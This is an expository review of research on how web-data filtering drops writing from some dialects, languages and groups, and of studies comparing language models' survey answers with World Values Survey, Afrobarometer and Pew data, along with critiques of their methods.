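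Language filters can also remove pages written in English. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the pages on which 10.3 million websites describe their owners, extracted topics, occupations and places from them, and ran ten filters on the pages. Some English identifiers overlooked English from certain parts of the world. If the Ugandan farmer got online and wrote about his goats in the local variety of English, a program might label his page as not English.

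A **blocklist** is a list of forbidden words, mostly sexual terms and slurs. In the simplest version, one match deletes the whole page. Google used such a list for the English version of C4. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues reconstructed what it had deleted and used a statistical model to guess each document's dialect from its words. The list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It had also removed non-pornographic pages by and about gay people.

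Those audits measure deletion by dialect, so they come close to showing whose writing the filters remove. But the dialect labels are guesses that depend on vocabulary, and so does the blocklist. If a classifier partly recognises a dialect by its swear words, the audit will overstate the blocklist's bias against that dialect.

To build a quality classifier, developers choose a reference collection of writing they consider good and train a small model to tell it from ordinary web pages. The classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles the reference, and developers remove pages with low scores. OpenAI used a quality classifier for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended as the reference.

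Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt that classifier and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. These newspapers make a useful comparison because their writers are similar in age and cover similar events but come from different neighbourhoods. The classifier gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not correlate with how factual a news source was. Lucy and colleagues later found that some quality classifiers behave like topic filters, so a well-written page can fail because of its subject.

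These findings concern English in the United States, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for Bengali, but the same mechanism applies. Wikipedia is among the few large, clean sources a developer could use as a Bengali reference collection, and its prose is very different from the way a grandmother in Sylhet speaks.

Finally, **deduplication** removes pages that are copies or near-copies of others. This stops a model from memorising text that is repeated many times, and it reduces material that is overrepresented in small languages, such as the same psalm on forty websites. FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but keeps those that recur across crawls. Li and colleagues count 118 million state-media articles in the two collections, and removing duplicates across crawls as well would reduce that to 58 million. Deduplication doesn't limit how many different texts each author contributes,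 so a few prolific writers can still be overrepresented.

Some text is missing before any filter runs because publishers ask crawlers not to collect it. Li and colleagues think this explains a sudden change in English-language state media in late 2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and pages from government-controlled outlets fell much less. The controlled outlets' share of state media pages reached 93% in 2025, up from 39% in 2013. Part of the rise comes from a recent reclassification of American international broadcasters as controlled, but under the 2022 classification the share still rises steeply, from 33% to 82%. The effect on English is small because state media make up only 0.19% of English pages. It would be much larger in a language with few other publishers.

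### An audit of word lists and toxicity classifiers

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), the most recent audit, tests filters meant to remove hateful or sexual text. It also covers guardrails, models that check what users write and what a system answers once it is in use. Guardrails can block a view even if it survived pretraining.

Stranisci and colleagues took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl and split them into sentences. They used word lists and a program that recognises names to mark sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of the world. Then they applied four filters: the list of sexual words used for C4, a list of slurs, the toxicity classifier used for Dolma, an open training collection, and a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The C4 list flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and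 47.3% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

All three guardrails flagged women and transgender people more often than men and cisgender people, but only one of the four filters did, although the abstract reports that these groups are "significantly over-flagged across systems". The slur list flagged men and women equally, at 6.0%, and flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people. The Dolma classifier's rates for men and women differed by 2 points, and the last classifier flagged almost nothing.

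The C4 list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% of the same sentences. The 99.3% rate suggests that the sample included a batch of similar pages, perhaps adult advertisements. For South Asia, the C4 list flagged an unremarkable 43.4%, but the Dolma classifier flagged 45.2%, its highest rate for any region in the analysis. The classifier flagged 29.0% for Western Europe.

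According to the description of the method, these figures cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't measure the chance that a filter will delete a page about women or South Asia. Suppose a word list catches 100 sentences about men and 100 about women, and other filters catch 100 more about men and 50 more about women. The word list's rate is then 50% for men and 67% for women, although it caught the same number of each. The published figures also don't quite fit the description. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the four rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to 77%. The gaps between groups may be real, but their size is uncertain.

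Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One of these sentences, flagged by the Dolma classifier, explained how doctors examine warts. The sample contained extra cases on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so the share of bad decisions in ordinary use could be quite different. The students' agreement with each other was only moderate.

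This audit is also an imperfect measure of who is missing, because it counts mentions of people instead of identifying authors. A novelist in Toronto may write a sentence about a Bangladeshi woman, and a Bangladeshi woman may write a page that mentions nobody's gender or country. The older audits of dialects and school newspapers came closer, because they tried to establish who was writing.

### Why developers filter anyway

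The raw web is full of spam, menus, pornography and pages that programs wrote for search engines. Training on each token takes computing time, so developers prefer text that teaches the model something. Stranisci and colleagues cite work by Longpre and colleagues (2024) in which filtering out toxic text made models produce less unsafe text but also lowered their scores on standard tests. The audit by Stranisci and colleagues shows that filters also err by letting unsafe text through. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail classified between 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe.

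The case for filtering is stronger in one way for small languages. If 99% of a "Fijian" collection is not Fijian, training a model on the unfiltered collection means training it mostly on junk, which does nothing to represent Fijian speakers.

Filtering mistakes do more harm in languages with little text online. FineWeb holds over 15 trillion tokens of English, and a developer who wrongly threw out a third of it would still have 10 trillion. A language with a few thousand pages may have only one first-hand account of a wedding. Developers therefore have reason to set the threshold separately for each language and have speakers read what the filter removes. That takes more work, and a company that supports a hundred languages may decide it isn't worth doing for one with few paying users. Some projects record new speech and text because no filter can recover what nobody wrote down.

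### From frequency to judgement

If the amount of text affects what a model says, researchers should be able to measure the link when both the text and the model are public. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) looks for this link in OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data.

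They counted how often the names of people, places, organisations, works of art and products occurred in OLMo's 7.4 trillion training tokens. From 5,000 names of each type, they kept the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent, 2,000 in all. Then they repeatedly asked two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which of two names was more popular, and turned each model's answers into a ranking. The rank correlation with the counts was 0.795 for the larger model and 0.737 for the smaller one, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

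Much of that comes from using a list of only very common and very rare names. A model that can tell a world-famous singer from a village football club will score well on such a list. The larger model's correlation was 0.509 among the frequent names alone and 0.308 among the rare ones. So frequency in the training data predicts the model's judgements, but only loosely when the names are about equally common.

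Mozafari and colleagues also conclude that the judgements follow the training data more closely than they follow real-world popularity, which they measure by visits to Wikipedia pages. Their results table gives the correlation of the training-data counts with the model's judgements and with Wikipedia visits (0.755). It does not test this conclusion, because it omits the correlation between the judgements and the visits. Famous things get both more mentions and more visits, so it is hard to tell which the model's answers reflect. The models had also been through post-training, which could have affected their answers.

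The finding suggests that if few web pages cover a Bengali singer whose songs 200 million people know by heart, a model might rank her below a minor British actor. That would be a factual error about fame that could be measured, but Mozafari and colleagues did not compare languages.

It would not be an error of values. "Which is more popular?" is nearly a question about frequency, so frequency helps to answer it, but "Should a daughter choose her own husband?" is a question about values. A model trained on millions of passages about slavery may still produce answers that condemn it, because most of those passages do. Similarly, counting mentions of arranged marriage would not show whether the writers approved of it, and post-training could change the model's answer afterwards.

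Researchers could run a better test with OLMo. They could search its training data for passages that approve or disapprove of arranged marriage, sort them by language, and retrain the model without some of them to see whether its answer changed.

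## Comparing a model's answers with the World Values Survey

Retraining a model is expensive, and few companies publish the text they train on. Most researchers therefore put survey questions to a trained model and look for the people whose answers are most like the model's. The World Values Survey suits this well. Its interviewers mostly question people face to face at home, so its national samples should include people who have never been online.

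### The study that set the pattern

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues asked an OpenAI model the questions from the survey's 2017–2022 round. They call the model only "GPT", but *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating AI systems, identifies it as GPT-3.5. Atari and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each question, about as many as a small national sample, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. After they cleaned the data, 262 variables remained.

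The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by those in a group of nations that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from the answers of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

Atari and colleagues' main result was that the less a nation's culture resembles that of the United States, the less its people's answers tended to resemble the model's. For each nation, they correlated people's average answers with the model's across all the questions to get a similarity score. They then compared these scores with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of the 65 nations. The correlation was −0.70, where −1 would mean that similarity fell in a straight line as distance increased.

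This figure comes from the survey questions, although the abstract attaches it to psychological tasks, which were a separate test. In one task, the model was given three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and had to pick the two that go together. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, which belongs to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which is used on it. The model's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

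Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is that WEIRD people wrote most of the training data ("WEIRD in, WEIRD out"), but they did not test this. They also found that a nation's similarity to the model correlated more strongly with the logarithm of its income per head (0.85) than with the share of its people online (0.69). This is a reason for caution, because one might expect internet access to be the better predictor if absence from the web were the only cause.

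### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) examined in more detail which features of a country predict a close match with a model's answers. They put 47 WVS questions about social values, attitudes and stereotypes to GPT-3.5 Instruct, and compared its answers with those of people in 64 countries and territories. They chose an older model because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused to answer more often, and tended to give probabilities so extreme that they were hard to compare with the spread of answers in a population.

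The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each option, rather than collecting answers one by one, and scaled these probabilities to add up to 100%. This gives the model a percentage for each option, just as the survey does for a country, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far apart the two sets of percentages are. It is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one set into the other, multiplied by the number of options it has to move across. Dividing by the largest possible distance, which is the number of options minus one, puts every question on a scale from 0 (identical percentages) to 1 (the model entirely at one end of the options and the country entirely at the other).

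Suppose people in a country and a model answer a question with four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", as follows. Each running total adds an option's share of the answers to the shares of the options above it.

| Option | Country | Model | Country, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
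| 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The normalised distance is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33, which means the average answer would have to move by one option out of a possible three. Unlike a simple count of mismatches, the measure treats "strongly disagree" as further from "strongly agree" than "agree" is. But it doesn't show direction, so a model can be equally far from two countries on opposite sides of it.

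Qi and colleagues averaged the distance over all 47 questions for each country, using two prompts. One told the model to answer as an average person living in "a certain country", and the other named the country. The first comes close to testing the model's default values, although telling it to answer as an average person may itself change the answers.

### Income, the West and internet freedom

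The label WEIRD has five parts, and Qi and colleagues measured each one separately. A country was either Western or not, and they used average years of schooling, an index of industrial performance, national income per head and a rating of political rights for the rest. Taken one at a time, all five went with a closer match. Rich countries also tend to have more schooling and more factories, however, so a regression that included all five was needed to separate them:

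| Part of WEIRD | β | p |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | −0.47 | 0.004 |
| Western | −0.32 | 0.047 |
| Democratic | −0.13 | 0.185 |
| Educated | −0.12 | 0.355 |
| Industrialised | 0.01 | 0.908 |

The β for income means that if one country is a standard deviation richer than another and otherwise alike, its distance from the model is 0.47 standard deviations smaller. Only income and being Western were statistically significant. Qi and colleagues call income the strongest predictor, but the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.16 for each of the top two predictors, so the difference between their coefficients could easily be due to chance.

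A second analysis supports the idea that how well the model matches a country depends on more than whether the country is Western. Qi and colleagues sorted the countries into four groups by how well the model matched them on each question when the prompt named the country. The model matched two groups clearly better than the others. One contained the English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America, and the other contained the main East Asian countries and Russia. A researcher who used Japan or South Korea to represent "the non-West" would therefore greatly underestimate the model's bias.

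A country's income cannot affect a model directly, so something must connect the two. Mediation analysis tests whether a third variable, called a mediator, accounts for part of a relationship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country one standard deviation richer than another has an internet that is 0.5 standard deviations freer. Suppose also that, among countries with the same income, each additional standard deviation of internet freedom goes with a distance 0.4 standard deviations smaller. Internet freedom would then account for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 standard deviations of the income effect. The part of the income effect that no mediator accounts for is called the direct effect.

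Qi and colleagues used three proxies for a country's presence in the training data: the number of people online, the share of people online, and a rating of internet freedom by Freedom House, an American organisation. They dropped the number of people online because it had no correlation with how well the model matched a country. The share of people online did not significantly account for the effect of income or of being Western. Internet freedom accounted for part of both effects. For income, the effect through internet freedom was between −0.15 and −0.20, depending on the prompt, which was roughly a quarter of the total. The remaining direct effect was between −0.44 and −0.53.

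This is evidence against the simple explanation that the model's values differ from poor people's because so many poor people are offline. If that were right, the share of people online should have accounted for a good part of the income effect.

The analysis doesn't refute the story, though, because it compares countries, while the story is about people within them. A national average reveals little about how the model compares with a country's offline villagers. Internet access is also a poor measure of who writes on the web, as the shortage of Bengali pages shows. And a non-significant result doesn't mean that access has no effect. Nearly everyone in rich countries is online, so with only 64 countries it is hard to separate the effect of access from that of income. Freedom House's rating, the stand-in that worked, includes obstacles to getting online, so it partly measures access too.

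The other parts of the rating cover censorship and violations of users' rights. In a country with heavy censorship, millions of people may write online every day without saying what they think. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes *The Economist*, describes some evidence that this affects models. Waight and colleagues, who also did the pretraining experiment with Chinese state media, asked GPT-3.5 and other models political questions in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English.

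But censorship can't be the main explanation for Qi and colleagues' results. The model matched the group that includes East Asia and Russia well, even though that group had no more internet freedom than the two poorly matched groups. Qi and colleagues suggest that the link with internet freedom may also partly reflect post-training, if the people who rate models' replies tend to live in countries with a free internet. Mediation analysis cannot settle this, because it assumes the order of cause and effect. Countries with a free internet also differ from others in religion and history, and any of these differences could bring their people's answers closer to the model's.

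Naming the country in the prompt made the match slightly better and weakened the relationship with income, without removing it.

### Websites per language

A language's share of the world's websites measures text more directly than a country's share of people online does. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o 94 WVS questions in 21 languages. They matched each language with one country and told the models to answer as a citizen of that country, which tested how well the models could describe the country's values. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the national average by at least 50% of that average.

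The number of websites in a language (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 72% of the variation in error rates for GPT-4-turbo and 44% for GPT-4o, the newer model. Error rates for Hindi and Swahili were lower than their few websites would suggest. Kazemi and colleagues guess that this is because people in India and Kenya use so much English. If so, Indians and Kenyans are like the Filipinos whose writing is in the training data but counts as English.

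However, the rule for counting errors is stricter when a country's average is low. On WVS questions about whether something is justifiable, 1 means never and 10 means always. If a country averages 2 on divorce and the model answers 3, the 50% difference counts as an error. If a country averages 7 and the model answers 4, the 43% difference does not, even though the answer is three times as far off. Countries where most people strongly condemn something will therefore have higher error rates for misses of the same size. If these are often countries whose languages have few websites, some of the correlation comes from how errors are counted. Ethics was one of three topics on which the languages with few websites did noticeably worse.

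Kazemi and colleagues left out Mandarin, which has plenty of websites, after the model did unusually badly on it. Including it would probably have weakened the correlation. They also did not adjust for income. Amharic, Burmese, Hausa and Shona have few websites and are spoken mainly in poor countries, so the apparent effect of the number of websites could be due to income. In the other study, the apparent effect of income could likewise be due to the amount of text.

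Kazemi and colleagues read the fall from 72% to 44% as a sign that OpenAI had added data from beyond the scraped web. That is plausible, but the gap between large and small languages narrowed partly because the newer model did worse on some large ones, especially American English.

A model that gets better at writing a language, such as Bengali, may not express values closer to those of its speakers. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared models from three families with WVS data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched people's values better. Among the OpenAI and OLMo models, there was no consistent relationship. All four languages have a lot of web text, so this result does not contradict the one about websites.

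### Models of 2025 and 2026

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, but newer models show the same pattern. In 2026 *The Economist* put WVS questions to 25 leading models and placed them on two scales that researchers use to compare countries. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic security to an emphasis on personal freedom. According to Why Evolution Is True, most models favored secular values and personal freedom, as rich Western democracies do, and generally more strongly. The exception was xAI's Grok, which was high on personal freedom but more traditional than nearly every country.

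The models overshoot the Western countries, which is odd because a model that had simply absorbed the average Westerner's views should land among those countries. Perhaps people who write a lot online are more secular than their neighbours, which would be a coverage error inside rich countries. Or perhaps post-training makes models more secular. A comparison with national averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

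*The Economist* also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Its answers rated God as extremely important, described Talkie as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain", and supported law and order more strongly than those of any of the leading models. This is good evidence that the training text affects the values a model expresses, although Talkie presumably also differs from the others in size and post-training.

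Where a developer is based seems to affect a model's values less than one might expect. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models. Yet a DeepSeek model firmly rejected the idea that Taiwan is an independent country. Developers may control a model's answers on the subjects they care about and let the training text determine the rest.

The most detailed of the recent tests is *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026). It put 101 questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, covering 13 combinations of country and language, and used the same normalised distance for most questions. When the questions were in the local language and didn't mention a country, the models' average distances from people interviewed in that language were between 0.32 and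 0.35. Three of the four models were slightly further away than when asked in English, and Gemini was closer by only about 0.01. So someone who writes to one of these models in Arabic or Hindi should not expect its answers to reflect local values any better.

The models did better when asked to predict how a person from the country would answer. GPT-5.4's distance fell from 0.34 to 0.27, and the other models also improved.

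Wedgwood and colleagues appear to have scored a single answer for each question, country and prompt, which may be why these distances look large. (Their 21,008 results are exactly 101 questions × 13 country-language pairs × 16 combinations of model and prompt.) A single answer can't match the spread of answers from people who disagree. For the country in the table above, the best single answer is the second option, and its distance is (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.27. A score of that size may therefore be the best a single answer can get, and it is not comparable with the scores Qi and colleagues calculated from a full set of probabilities.

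### Option order, wording and chance

A person who thinks divorce is wrong will usually say so whether "never justifiable" comes first or last in the list of options, but models are less reliable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from the WVS and Pew surveys to five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers in 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

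How a model generates its answers also affects how close they are to a country's. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested four small open models and measured distance by the average squared difference between answers. By this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning first and drew its answers at random according to its probabilities, it was 0.022 from the United States, about as close as another Western country. When the same model always chose the most probable next token, it was 0.188 away, much further than Germany is from Iran.

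The Mistral model's average answers roughly matched those of Americans, but the correlations between its answers did not. In any country, people's answers to some questions are related to their answers to others. For example, those who want a larger role for religion may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický found that the pattern of these correlations in Mistral's answers differed more from the American pattern than the patterns of any two countries he compared differed from each other.

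These results are good reasons to distrust any exact ranking, such as the finding that GPT's answers are closer to Uruguay's than to Canada's. They cast less doubt on the broad pattern, which is that the models' answers are close to those of rich, Western countries. If changes in format moved answers in random directions, different studies would find the models close to different countries, but they keep finding this same pattern.

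A more serious possibility is that the measure itself produces the pattern. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, a conference paper, reports on 43 models that answered questions from an American census survey. It found that models favoured options with certain labels, such as "A", and that their answers became close to uniformly random once the researchers shuffled the options to correct for this.

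Random answers are closer to some countries' answers than to others'. Suppose a model gives each of four options 25%. Its distance is 0.17 from a country whose respondents split 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and 0.43 from a nearly unanimous country that splits 85, 10, 4 and 1%. A model with no values would therefore seem to share the values of the countries with the most internal disagreement. Kazemi and colleagues found that opinions were especially divided among respondents who answered in English, so a model that answers at random might well look American. Qi and colleagues do not report checking their results against random answers, although this would be easy to do.

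This may not explain everything. The models *The Economist* tested landed in a corner of the map, whereas random answers would have put them near the middle. The similarity scores in *Which Humans?* depend on whether a model and a nation score high on the same questions, and random answers would not produce that pattern if all the questions are on a common scale. The census survey is also mainly about people's circumstances, such as their housing and income. A model has no such circumstances, so it may be more likely to guess on those questions than on one about divorce.

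In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) dispute that models consistently favour any group. They found that a model's answers on each topic vary little and are strongly biased, but that the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. A model might answer like a retired farmer on one topic and like a student on the next.

Both findings can be true. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100 a model's answers lean 5 points towards the secular side, and that each answer also has a random error of around 30 points. The lean is too small to see on any one question. Averaged over 262 questions, the random error shrinks to about 30 ÷ √262 ≈ 2 points, and the lean becomes visible. Atari and colleagues found a similar pattern. GPT was unlike any nation on two of the main dimensions along which nations' answers vary, but its nearest neighbours overall were still WEIRD countries.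 However, the claim by Boelaert and colleagues implies that a model's position on one topic is a poor guide to its position on another. Khan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they tried to predict cultural alignment on some dimensions from alignment on others.

Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* that models' moral judgements varied much less from country to country than people's did. This would matter a great deal for small societies, because the ways their values differ from the average are what could be lost. But the evidence is weak. The largest model they tested had 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They also replaced missing answers with zero on a scale that starts at 1, so a country where many people said "don't know" would look stricter than it is.

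### Whom the survey reaches

The WVS covers few of the world's poorest countries, so these studies provide the least evidence about places where most people are offline. They show how the gap between a model's answers and those of survey respondents changes between middle-income and rich countries, but extending that trend to the poorest countries is guesswork.

Researchers then narrow the samples further. Kazemi and colleagues used only languages with at least 175 interviews, which excludes minorities who speak a small language. Wedgwood and colleagues included only one country in sub-Saharan Africa, Kenya, and compared model answers with those of Kenyans who had chosen or agreed to be interviewed in English. They have probably had more schooling than other Kenyans and are more likely to be online.

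Translation is a problem even for the people interviewers reach. Native speakers who checked the questionnaires for Kazemi and colleagues reported that the Hausa version uses a word for terrorism where the English version has "crime". The English question about working mothers is whether children suffer when their mother works for pay, while the Vietnamese one is about a mother who spends too much time working. Researchers who ask a model the English questions and compare its answers with Vietnamese ones will mistake some differences in translation for differences in values.

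None of the studies discussed here compares a model with offline respondents separately, and national averages can't replace that comparison. In the invented country, 60% of internet users but only 46.4% of the whole population agree that a daughter should choose her own husband. A model that agrees 60% of the time matches internet users exactly but is 13.6 points from the national figure. The same model would also be 13.6 points from the national figure in a country where users and non-users agree at the same rate, 46.4%.

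The WVS could help tell such cases apart. Bagchi and Kirs used an earlier round to compare internet users with non-users. With similar data from a recent round, a researcher could measure how far a model's answers are from those of each group in the same country. If the two distances were about equal and the groups gave similar answers, more text from people who are already online could make up for much of what is missing. If the model's answers were much further from those of the non-users, filling the gap would take text or speech from the non-users themselves.

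## Asking a model to answer for African and Asian survey respondents

A persona prompt alone may get a model to answer as Malawian farmers would, if outsiders have written enough about them. Africa is a good place to test this because most people there are offline and door-to-door interviewers have collected real answers to compare with the model's.

### From survey respondents to prompts

Surveys record facts about each respondent as well as opinions. Researchers turn some of these facts into a description, such as "you live in a rural part of Malawi and have no bank account", and put it in the prompt. They ask the model a question from the same survey and compare its answers with those of respondents who fit the description. Researchers either have the model answer as one person at a time and average its answers over many personas, or ask it to estimate what percentage of a group would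 choose each option.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, used the second method for post-trained models. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including round 9 of the Afrobarometer survey. They took 213 questions from that survey, with an average of 52,900 responses per question from 39 countries. They could group respondents by 11 variables, including whether they live in a town or the countryside, whether they have a bank account and how often they go without a cash income. These are rough proxies for being offline. All the prompts were in English.

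The score depends on the share of answers one would have to change to turn the model's prediction into the real distribution. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this measure ignores how far apart the options are. Suppose that 50% of a group expect their country to become more democratic, 30% expect no change and 20% expect it to become less so, while the model predicts 60%, 25% and 15%. One would have to change 10% of the predicted answers. For someone who knew nothing and guessed a third for each option, it would be 16.7%. The score is

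100 × (1 − 10 ÷ 16.7) = 40

so a perfect prediction gets 100 and one no better than the uninformed guess gets 0. (In place of the 16.7, Hu and colleagues use the average for the whole dataset.)

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 across the benchmark, and ten models scored below 0. Larger models generally did better. All 45 date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

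### The African results

Hu and colleagues report that models did best on ordinary survey questions, and they give Afrobarometer as an example alongside OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions. But their regression suggests that models did worse on Afrobarometer than on most of the other datasets. It estimates how far predictions were from the real answers in each dataset, after adjusting for the model and for how much people disagreed. Afrobarometer appears to be the baseline, since the regression lists the other 19 datasets. The share of wrongly placed answers was 10.8 percentage points lower for OpinionQA than for Afrobarometer, and 3.7 points lower for Latinobarómetro, a similar survey of Latin America. Only a dataset of joke ratings and a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes had a higher share than Afrobarometer, and the difference for the questionnaire could be chance.

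Both results can be true because an uninformed guess is far off where most respondents agree, so a model can easily beat it and still miss by a wide margin. The regression doesn't show why the predictions for African respondents were worse. The surveys ask different questions, and some may be harder to predict.

Hu and colleagues published results for particular groups only with five surveys pooled, and about a quarter of the test cases came from Afrobarometer. The score usually fell when the prompt described a group instead of the general population. It fell by 4.5 points for groups defined by income or social standing, 3.2 for urban or rural residence and 1.2 for gender. The largest fall, 9.9 points, was for groups defined by how religious they are, which is not among the Afrobarometer variables. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the falls would probably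 be smaller on an ordinary questionnaire.

SimBench leaves out any group with fewer than 300 respondents, so small groups are missing even from this test. Some of Afrobarometer's national samples have only 1,200 respondents, and an ethnic group that lives in just one of those countries would have to make up at least a quarter of the sample to be included.

### Asian opinion on religion

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed Asian study, used Pew surveys about religion from 12 countries and territories, including India, Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. Its main comparison seems not to have given the models a persona. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 on questions that did not mention religion and 0.902 on those that did. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.946 and 0.899.

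Shankar and colleagues offer only weak evidence for singling out religion as a subject on which models consistently fail. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse on demographic questions (0.888) than on religious ones, and two other measures of distance hardly changed on the religious questions.

Adding "You are a citizen of" and the country's name to the prompt brought the models' answers on religion closer to people's. Using the local language also helped some open models, in contrast to what Wedgwood and colleagues found for newer ones. With Sinhala prompts for Sri Lanka, a Gemma model's divergence from real answers fell from 0.47 to 0.32, where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. By another measure, the divergence barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.47. A very small Llama model remained far from Taiwanese opinion, at 0.88 in English and 0.81 in Chinese.

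### Too little disagreement within a group

Suppose 70% of the people in a district think parents should choose a daughter's husband. A model asked 500 times to answer as someone from the district may give that view every time. Its answers match the majority view but leave out the other 30%, which researchers call flattening.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, drew 500 answers from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to each of 193 World Values Survey questions for ten groups, including Latin Americans, people from the Middle East and older people. Naming the group brought the distribution of answers closer to the real one for nine of the ten. But the model's answers were already less varied than people's when no group was named, and naming one made them less varied still. Sometimes nearly all the model's answers to a question were the same.

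Post-training may be part of the cause. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after it. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, but the gain shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions post-training lowered them. Part of this may be due to the method, since they read probabilities directly from the models before post-training but had the post-trained models write out percentages.

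### A group as outsiders see it

If most English text about a district comes from a charity that drills wells, a model answering as a villager may name water as the main problem, even though the villagers complain about the road. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), whom Hu and colleagues cite, warn that models used in place of research participants can misportray groups as well as flatten them.

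Shankar and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They gave GPT-4o-mini favourable and unfavourable scenarios about Indian religious communities, asked it to choose the more plausible ones, and converted its choices into chess-style ratings. The unfavourable scenarios rated 29 points higher than the favourable ones for Shia Muslims and 23 points higher for Sunni Muslims, but 13 points lower for Hindus. These gaps are modest, since a 29-point lead means the unfavourable scenario would be chosen about 54% of the time, and the model was not given a persona. Still, few Shia Muslims would find unfavourable scenarios about their own community more plausible than favourable ones.

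A persona can go wrong in a similar way when the model infers too much from one trait. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn real people's survey answers into short descriptions. The descriptions predicted those people's other answers better when they expressed a view and also discouraged broader conclusions from it than when they only expressed the view. For example, a model may take opposition to homosexuality as a sign of generally conservative views. In a country where nearly everyone opposes homosexuality, such opposition is almost no help in predicting a person's other politics.

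### Correct averages, wrong links

Libovický's Mistral model came close to Americans' average answers but linked opinions differently than Americans did. The same can happen across groups. Suppose the groups in a survey that most value obedience in children are also the most religious. A model might give the right overall figures for obedience and religious belief but assign the strongest belief to the groups that value obedience least.

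To test for this, Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to each question, then measured how strongly the averages for each pair of questions correlated across the ten groups. The pattern for Phi-3 with personas had a correlation of 0.63 with the pattern for real people. The patterns from two random halves of the survey data had a correlation of 0.999 with each other. When they combined the questions into 12 broad topics, such as ethical values, the model's correlation with real people fell to 0.36.

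The test shows whether differences between groups fit together, but not whether a single simulated person's opinions do. The model answered each question separately, so no simulated person completed the questionnaire. Phi-3 is also far smaller than leading models.

*Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found a related problem within single questions. It used the design of Boelaert and colleagues, with four WVS questions and up to 687 narrow groups, such as employed married women of a certain age and education in one country. It measured how close the model's answers were to each group's (accuracy), whether those answers differed between groups by the right amount, and whether the right pairs of groups were far apart (structure).

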